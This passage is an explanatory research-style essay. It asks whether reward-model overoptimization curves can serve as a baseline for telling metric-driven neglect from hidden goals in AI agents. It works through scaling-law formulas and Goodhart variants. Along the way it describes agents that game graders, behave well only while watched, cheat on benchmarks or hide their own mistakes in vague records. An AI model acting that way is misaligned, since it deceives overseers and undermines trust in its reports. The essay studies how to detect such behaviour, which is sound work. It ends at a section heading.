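# Reward-model overoptimization curves as a baseline for metric gaming by AI agents

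## The question and the terms it needs

Reward model overoptimization occurs when training or selection pushes a language model too far toward an imperfect learned score, so that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Developers rely on such scores because paying people to judge every answer costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that the effect is regular enough to plot as a curve and fit with a formula. Their curves describe models that answer single prompts. The question here is whether such curves could also predict how far an AI agent, meaning a language model that takes many steps with tools, will neglect unmeasured work purely because its training favoured measured work.

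Suppose a software company scores its support agent on tickets closed. The company also wants the agent to record the cause of each fault so that engineers can fix the bug, but nobody scores those records. At the start, engineers can use 80% of the records. After several rounds of training on the closure score, the agent closes many more tickets, but engineers can use only 50% of its records.

The metric could explain the agent's vague records. A careful record takes steps that could have been used on the next ticket, so each round of training that favoured closures also slightly favoured skimping on records. This can happen without the agent representing records as something to avoid. Alternatively, the agent may be pursuing something other than the metric. Perhaps some of the faults trace back to its own earlier changes, and it has picked up a tendency to hide its mistakes, which vague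 records help it do.

The company should respond differently in the two cases. If the metric caused the problem, the company can score a sample of the records, put less weight on closures or stop training earlier, and the records should recover. If the agent is hiding mistakes, scoring the records may only teach it to write tidy ones that name the wrong cause, which would remove the symptom that revealed the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives a reason to take that risk seriously. It distinguishes two kinds of model that can game a test. One follows a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped. The other, a "reward-seeker", forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. A reward-seeker and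 a well-behaved model can look identical while a grader is watching, so training against bad behaviour may change only the reward-seeker's beliefs about what earns reward.

The two explanations can also overlap, as they do in reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it tended to increase as training went on. It seems that optimizing for a metric can produce something that looks like a goal.

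### The baseline as a null hypothesis

In statistics, the null hypothesis is the dull explanation that a study has to rule out before claiming an interesting one. For the support agent, the dull explanation is that the metric alone caused the neglect. The proposal is to first predict how much neglect the pressure on closures would produce by itself. This prediction is the incentive-only baseline, and the deviation is observed neglect minus the baseline. The share of usable records fell by 30 percentage points. If the baseline is a fall of 20 points, the remaining 10 still need explaining. If the baseline is 30, the records are not evidence of hidden goals, though they don't rule them out either.

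*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) makes the general case for this kind of discipline. It compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers noted the chimps' most impressive combinations of signs without estimating how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after one of the researchers, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted everything his chimp signed and found that the trainers had been cueing it. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar gap in some scheming studies. In one, on models that cheat at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might also just have been playing badly.

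The right baseline for the support agent's records is 60%, the level expected after the predicted 20-point fall from the original 80%. A baseline of 100% would count ordinary sloppiness as evidence, because the agent never wrote perfect records. As Summerfield and colleagues write, "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis." A baseline of 80% is better, but it would still attribute to the agent's goals the decline caused by the metric.

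*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews work that instead uses "baseline" to mean the result of taking no action, or of performing no optimization. In that sense, the support agent's baseline would be the 80%.

### Scores, policies and pressure

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule for acting, one that gives each possible output a probability. A reward model is a second model that scores the policy's outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual way to build one. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

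$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection tries to raise. It can come from a reward model or be a plain count, such as tickets closed. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as true quality. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges as the gold reward, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. This made the gold reward easy to measure at every point of the curve. As they point out, it also left out one source of error, since human labels can miss what people actually want. The support company has no ready-made gold reward, so it would have to pay engineers to judge the agent's whole output.

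There are two common ways to raise a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, over many repetitions. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

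where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n leaves the parameters alone. The policy writes $n$ answers, the proxy scores them all, and only the top one goes out. A larger $n$ means more pressure.

The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in that expression is the KL divergence, which is also the usual unit of optimization pressure. It measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

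$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y) \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Suppose the support agent's behaviour has just two outcomes, a usable record or a useless one. The old probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, and the new ones are 0.5 and 0.5. Then

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}$$

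A full calculation over every possible transcript, instead of two labels, always gives the same divergence or a larger one. If training had gone well and every record had become usable, the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.8)$, again 0.223 nats. KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved, but not whether it has improved.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence with the shortcut $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0 for a single answer, 0.64 nats for four and about 4.5 for 256. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the same expression as an upper bound, and the two-outcome example shows why that is safer. Suppose a useless record always comes with more closures than a usable one. Best-of-four then sends out a usable record only when all four attempts contain one, which happens $0.8^4$ or 41% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.36 nats.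 The shortcut gives 0.64 because it is exact only when no two answers tie.

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An overoptimization curve shows this effect by plotting gold reward against optimization pressure. Gold reward rises at first, because a decent proxy tracks quality, and then stalls or drops. Overoptimization is the part of the curve where more proxy reward no longer brings more gold reward. The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to these curves use the square root of the KL divergence and two coefficients.

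Wang, Du and colleagues use a capture index to summarize how much of a gain is real. The index is one minus the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain, with both rewards on a common scale and both gains measured from the same starting point. If the proxy rises by 1.0 and gold by 0.6, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in true quality. An index above 1 means that true quality fell. They compute the index only when the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is small.

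Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it, for instance by closing tickets whose problem remains unsolved. Neglecting an unmeasured task is milder. The support agent may solve the problem in every ticket it closes, and the fault records can still get worse. Much of the published evidence on agents concerns hacking, so it applies only indirectly to neglect.

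### The nearest published work

A few searches of preprints found no published baseline of this kind for deployed agents, though a wider search might find one. For now, using overoptimization curves as a baseline is a proposal that combines results from separate lines of work.

The closest theoretical work is *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). Wang and Huang borrow an economic model of workers with several tasks and derive a "distortion index", which compares the weight an agent effectively puts on each quality with the weight its principal (the person or firm it works for) puts on it. They intend the index to predict, before deployment, which qualities an agent will neglect and how badly. They have not tested it and leave controlled experiments to future work. Wang, Du and colleagues call this model a theoretical counterpart to their capture index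 but do not use one to predict the other.

Among empirical studies, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) comes closest to a real forecast. The researchers trained small language models on programming problems whose test systems contained known loopholes, and tried to predict the training step at which at least half of the attempts would exploit one. Their simulator learned from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then predicted that step for eight unseen training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, which suggests that identical training runs differ considerably. The rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking would reach half of the attempts. These results show that gaming can be predicted from training conditions in at least some cases. But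 they concern hacking during training, and a baseline for the support agent needs to predict how much the honest work that nobody scores will decline.

Measurements of finished agents are easier to find, but they lack a prediction of how much cheating each agent's training would produce by itself. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments with planted opportunities to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Without that prediction, nobody can say whether either rate is higher or lower than metric pressure would explain.

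### Four premises

The baseline works only if four things hold, and each of them is open to doubt.

1. The curve has a stable form. A formula from past experiments must also describe the new agent, including one whose proxy is a count of closed tickets and not a reward model. Gao and colleagues themselves warn that their synthetic set-up might not carry over to the real world. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down.

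2. A fall in total reward can be translated into neglect of particular tasks. Gold reward is one number. The same drop could come from worse fault records, from ruder replies or from a bit of both, and the company needs to know what to expect for the records.

3. Someone can measure the pressure on a deployed agent. KL divergence needs the starting policy as well as the current one, and a company that rents its agent usually has only the latter. Even with both in hand, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n for the same effect. A working agent may have been through both.

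4. A deviation says something about goals. Ten unexplained points might reflect a wish to hide mistakes. They might also reflect a wrong estimate of the pressure, a second metric that the company forgot about, or a new batch of tickets with faults that are harder to diagnose.

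## What the overoptimization experiments found

A curve can serve as a baseline for the support agent only if its shape holds across systems. Most of the evidence for such a shape goes back to the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

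They then optimized policies against these proxies, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in others. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a smaller comparison added one with 6 billion. The main reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty of zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

To make the runs comparable, the researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means answers improved by half a standard deviation on average.

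The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give an example of a single prompt, a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Such a curve could at best predict the share of usable fault records over many tickets, and would help little in predicting the result for any particular ticket.

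### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the average gold reward $R$ followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The researchers estimated the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data, separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which the previous section also called $\beta$.

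To find the peak of either curve, set its slope to zero. The best-of-n formula multiplies out to $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, which has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$. The peak is therefore at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum gold score, but it is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement learning formula has slope $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. This is zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

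$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose that a best-of-n curve has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape. With the shortcut $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence, the formula gives:

| Answers drawn ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
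| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Drawing 10 answers gets more than 90% of the possible gain. The best result comes at about 43 answers, and by 1,000 the policy has lost a fifth of its peak gain. At about 180,000 the gain would be gone. The decline is slow relative to the number of answers, $n$, because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

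With the same two values, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at 106 nats. That number isn't comparable with the 2.8 nats for best-of-n, because each method has its own coefficients. But the reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.33 moves it from 106 nats to 58, while the best-of-n peak only moves from 2.8 to 2.3. A small error in a fitted coefficient can therefore put the predicted turning point of a training run far from the actual one.

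The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues think the formula probably fails for very light optimization. They tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated much worse. A power law would also have fixed it, but it needs a third coefficient, and its best fits were close to the logarithm anyway. They chose the formulas empirically rather than deriving them from theory.

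### Predicting the curve in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The invented curve above falls from 0.66 to 0.16 between 6 and 10 nats.

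The support for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and checked the predictions against the rest, but they had already seen the complete runs when they chose the formula.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did not find a good formula for the proxy score. The score looked roughly proportional to $d$, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n data well, and extrapolations were too low at high KL. This matters less for a baseline, because a company can measure its proxy directly, as it already does when it counts closed tickets. However, the formulas can't forecast the capture index, which depends on both the gold gain and the proxy gain.

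### What changes the coefficients

Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients can be partly predicted from the size of the proxy reward model, without running the whole experiment again. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. In reinforcement learning, they could use a single value of $\alpha$ for every proxy and let only $\beta$ vary. $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. Someone with curves for a few small proxies could therefore estimate the peak for a larger one in the same family.

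The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, although the coefficients followed no clear trend. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss (a measure of prediction error, for which guessing gives 0.693) was 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. There was some weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data.

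Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weak spots sooner. If the result holds generally, a forecaster could reuse a curve when the company upgrades its agent to a larger model. However, the evidence comes from only two policy sizes, both tiny by the standards of current agents.

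Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a larger penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, but its gold reward at that divergence did not change. The penalty made the run settle sooner, much like stopping it early. This would simplify forecasting, because only the final divergence would matter. But the researchers trust this result less than the others. In the comments on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper, they explained that they had only observed that the gold curves overlapped, and that the result was sensitive to other training settings.

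### How much the preference data can support

The missing rule for preference data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence that the policy may have from its starting point. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

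The rule comes from a simple model in which optimizing a policy means picking an answer from a long list. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, but had to choose the pairs without knowing how good the answers were or which prompt would come up. The starting policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to quality, so its expected gain is zero. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, as long as it stays within $K$ nats of the starting policy.

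Aouad and colleagues prove two upper limits on what the optimized policy can gain. One comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality in information theory connects the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution with its behaviour under the old one:

$$\text{average}_{\text{new}}(f) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) + \ln\big(\text{average}_{\text{old}}(e^f)\big)$$

Let $f$ be the gold reward above its mean, multiplied by some positive number $t$. The divergence is at most $K$. Because gold rewards under the starting policy follow a normal distribution, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing everything by $t$ gives

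$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those has an expected gain of zero. At best, then, the policy finds the best of about $2pM$ answers. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, and the limit works out as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$. Together:

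$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$ (an invented value), the data limit is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000. So 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. At 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise the limit.

They also show that a policy can get close to this limit. The developer compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers to rank them, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its budget allows. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. The rule keeps the same form when labels are noisy, but more data is needed to see it clearly.

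### Does gold reward fall or only level off?

According to this rule, the achievable gain levels off once $K$ exceeds the data limit, but the rule does not include the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof helps explain why. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons. Expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward under any policy that relies on those comparisons, so raising the proxy reward cannot lower the gold reward. Real reward models are not such good estimates. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget that grows faster than $\ln(pM)$ risks overoptimization, but their formula does not predict how steep the decline would be.

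Their experiments also focus on the peak of the curve. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold reward and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any $n$. They fitted their rule only to these maximum values, so the fits don't describe what happens at higher optimization pressure. A later section covers training runs from 2026 in which gold reward levels off.

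The maximum values matched the rule closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between ten versions of the proxy trained on different amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the rule explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

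The evidence for the square root is weaker than these percentages suggest. $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the first of those cases, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the graph of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ against $\ln M$ is almost a straight line, departing from one by at most about 4% of its range. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The data leave little doubt that returns to extra comparisons diminish quickly.

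The results also call for caution because the researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also did not train any policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as next steps. However, the rule fitted even though the gold scores for the four prompts they examined were not normally distributed.

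The result is only partly useful for the support agent. If the company trained a reward model on engineers' comparisons, it could use the rule to judge how much optimization that model can support. But a count of closed tickets isn't learned from comparisons, so it has no $M$. Counting more tickets makes the count more precise without making it a better measure of what the company wants.

### Training without a separate reward model

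Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The best known of these direct alignment methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Since these methods leave the policy no separate proxy to exploit, one might hope they would avoid overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL penalty. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs that allowed a large divergence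 peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues also found that a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Their data therefore support a hump that depends on the square root of KL, but don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

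Policy size had a clear effect here, unlike in the experiments with a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The two results may be consistent, because in direct alignment the policy also acts as the reward model. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger proxy, and larger proxies were more robust in the original experiment too.

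Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of overoptimization in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no relation between how accurately a model ranked pairs of answers and the quality of its own summaries. They found a weak relation for IPO, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size. A forecaster who uses these methods can't estimate the curve from ranking accuracy and has to measure output quality.

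### Better proxies and repeated training

The decline also depends on how a developer builds the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models and then tried to remove it. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The policy's reward was the lowest of the five scores in some runs and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models in others. Either way, an answer needs high scores from more than one model to earn a high reward. They also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges.

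With best-of-n, neither of these cautious scores led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 answers, or about 8.4 nats. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using a plain average of the five scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

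So two companies could apply the same pressure to the same policy with the same preference data, and gold reward would fall for the one using a single reward model but not for the one using an ensemble. The results of Coste and colleagues don't rule out a later decline, since the peak could lie beyond 8.4 nats. But a forecaster who took coefficients from a single reward model would predict a large decline for the company using an ensemble, and when no decline came, the agent would look unusually conscientious.

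Developers can also replace the proxy as they go. In iterated training, they collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimize again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same. Each round then adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln(d/k))$, and the total is

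$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Splitting the training into $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. They expected this relationship to stop holding when the rounds become too short, and left their assumptions for others to test.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward. In the first round, gold reward dropped below its starting level once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened in runs that restarted the policy from its original state each round. The best results came from restarting the policy and training each new reward model on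 the comparisons from all rounds so far. Even then, gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained.

These results cast doubt on the iterated formula's assumptions, though they don't test the formula directly. Its assumptions are that the policy continues from where the last round ended and that the coefficients stay constant. In the arrangement that worked best, the policy restarted from its initial state each round and the reward models kept improving. When Wolf and colleagues instead let the policy continue from the end of the previous round, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

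An agent's training history can therefore matter as well as its current distance from the original policy. Two agents could share that distance and have the same reward model, but one may have exploited a worse reward model in an earlier round, with effects that persisted. A formula that uses only the total KL divergence would predict the same quality for both.

### What a forecaster can take from the experiments

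The same general shape, a rise followed by a fall, appeared with both OpenAI's models and open ones, and in best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct alignment. It is a reasonable first guess for a fixed proxy. But the coefficients changed with the proxy's size, the amount of its training data and the optimization method, and using an ensemble or a new round of training also changed the curve. A forecaster therefore has to fit the coefficients again for each proxy and method.

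There is a simple way to do this and to check the formula at the same time. Dividing the best-of-n formula by $d$ gives

$$\frac{R}{d} = \alpha - \beta d$$

If the formula holds, a plot of $R/d$ against $d$ is a straight line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $-\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the plot should be straight against $\ln d$ instead. If the points clearly bend, the formula is wrong for this system and shouldn't be used to extrapolate.

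A line fitted to only two points is unreliable because a small measurement error can change its predictions substantially. On the invented curve, the true gold rewards are 0.61 at $n = 4$ and 0.80 at $n = 16$. Suppose the forecaster measures the first correctly but gets 0.85 for the second. The fitted line then predicts a gold reward of about 0.9 at $n = 1{,}000$, where the true value is 0.66, and places the peak beyond $n = 100$ instead of at 43. Measurements taken only while quality is still rising are a poor guide to when it will start to fall, so the forecaster also needs some from beyond the peak.

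None of these experiments used people to judge the final quality, and all of them measured one overall score for single answers. To fit a curve for the support agent, the company would need versions of the agent saved at several points in its training on ticket closures, and engineers willing to judge each version's work. A best-of-n curve would be easier to produce because it needs no training, but its coefficients would not apply to an agent trained with reinforcement learning.

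## Why true quality falls behind the score

The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe how gold reward behaves but don't explain why. A forecaster needs the explanation because optimizing a proxy can give disappointing results for several reasons, and only some of them make the work worse than it was before. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two matter most for the curves.

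### Noise in the score

In regressional Goodhart, true quality falls behind the score because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Suppose the support company tries many versions of its agent for a week and keeps the one that closes the most tickets. The winner is probably both better than average and lucky enough to have had an easy batch of tickets, so it will likely close fewer the next week.

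In the simplest model, the proxy is $X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero. To find the average gold reward of answers with a given proxy score, split $X$ into a multiple of the proxy and a remainder:

$$X = w(X + Z) + \text{remainder}$$

Choose $w$ so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. The covariance of $X$ with $X + Z$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, because $Z$ is independent of $X$. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with the proxy when

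$$\mathrm{Var}(X) - w\big(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\big) = 0$$

For normal variables like these, uncorrelated also means independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the proxy score is. Answers with a proxy score of $c$ then have an average gold reward of

$$c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If gold reward has variance 1, noise with variance 0.25 gives a slope of 0.8, and noise with variance 1 gives a slope of 0.5. Best-of-n would then produce these average gains:

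| Answers drawn ($n$) | Proxy gain (noise 0.25) | Gold gain (noise 0.25) | Proxy gain (noise 1) | Gold gain (noise 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With a noisier proxy, the proxy score rises more and gold reward rises less. But gold reward keeps rising in both cases, because the slope can never be negative. The capture index is 0.2 with less noise and 0.5 with more, at every $n$. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula for normal noise and an approximate version for noise that stays within narrow limits. Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so they conclude that either the noise broke these assumptions or something else was going on.

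*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat and recommends using Bayes' rule. Here, that means multiplying the proxy gain by 0.8 or 0.5. This corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Leaving the familiar cases

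Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length in general. Optimization then pushes the policy toward answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

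Suppose the true quality of an answer of $L$ hundred words is $4L - L^2/2$, and the training data contain answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. Their quality is 3.5, 6 and 7.5. A reward model that fits a straight line to these three points is off by at most a third of a point, so it looks accurate on the training data. But it predicts that quality will keep rising by 2 points for every 100 words. True quality peaks at 8 for 400 words, then falls to 6 for 600 and 0 for 800, where the model predicts almost 18.

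Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of extremal failure "model insufficiency", because the proxy is a simplification that works only near the observed cases. In the other type, which they call a change in regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal itself differs in extreme cases. For instance, an instrument may measure wind speed correctly up to its design limit but read too low beyond it, and no amount of data from ordinary days would reveal the problem.

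Extremal Goodhart is harder to forecast than the effect of noise in the proxy. A developer can estimate the noise by having people judge a sample of ordinary answers, but can learn little from that sample about answers the policy doesn't write yet. *Embedded Agency* compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

### What the coefficients might mean

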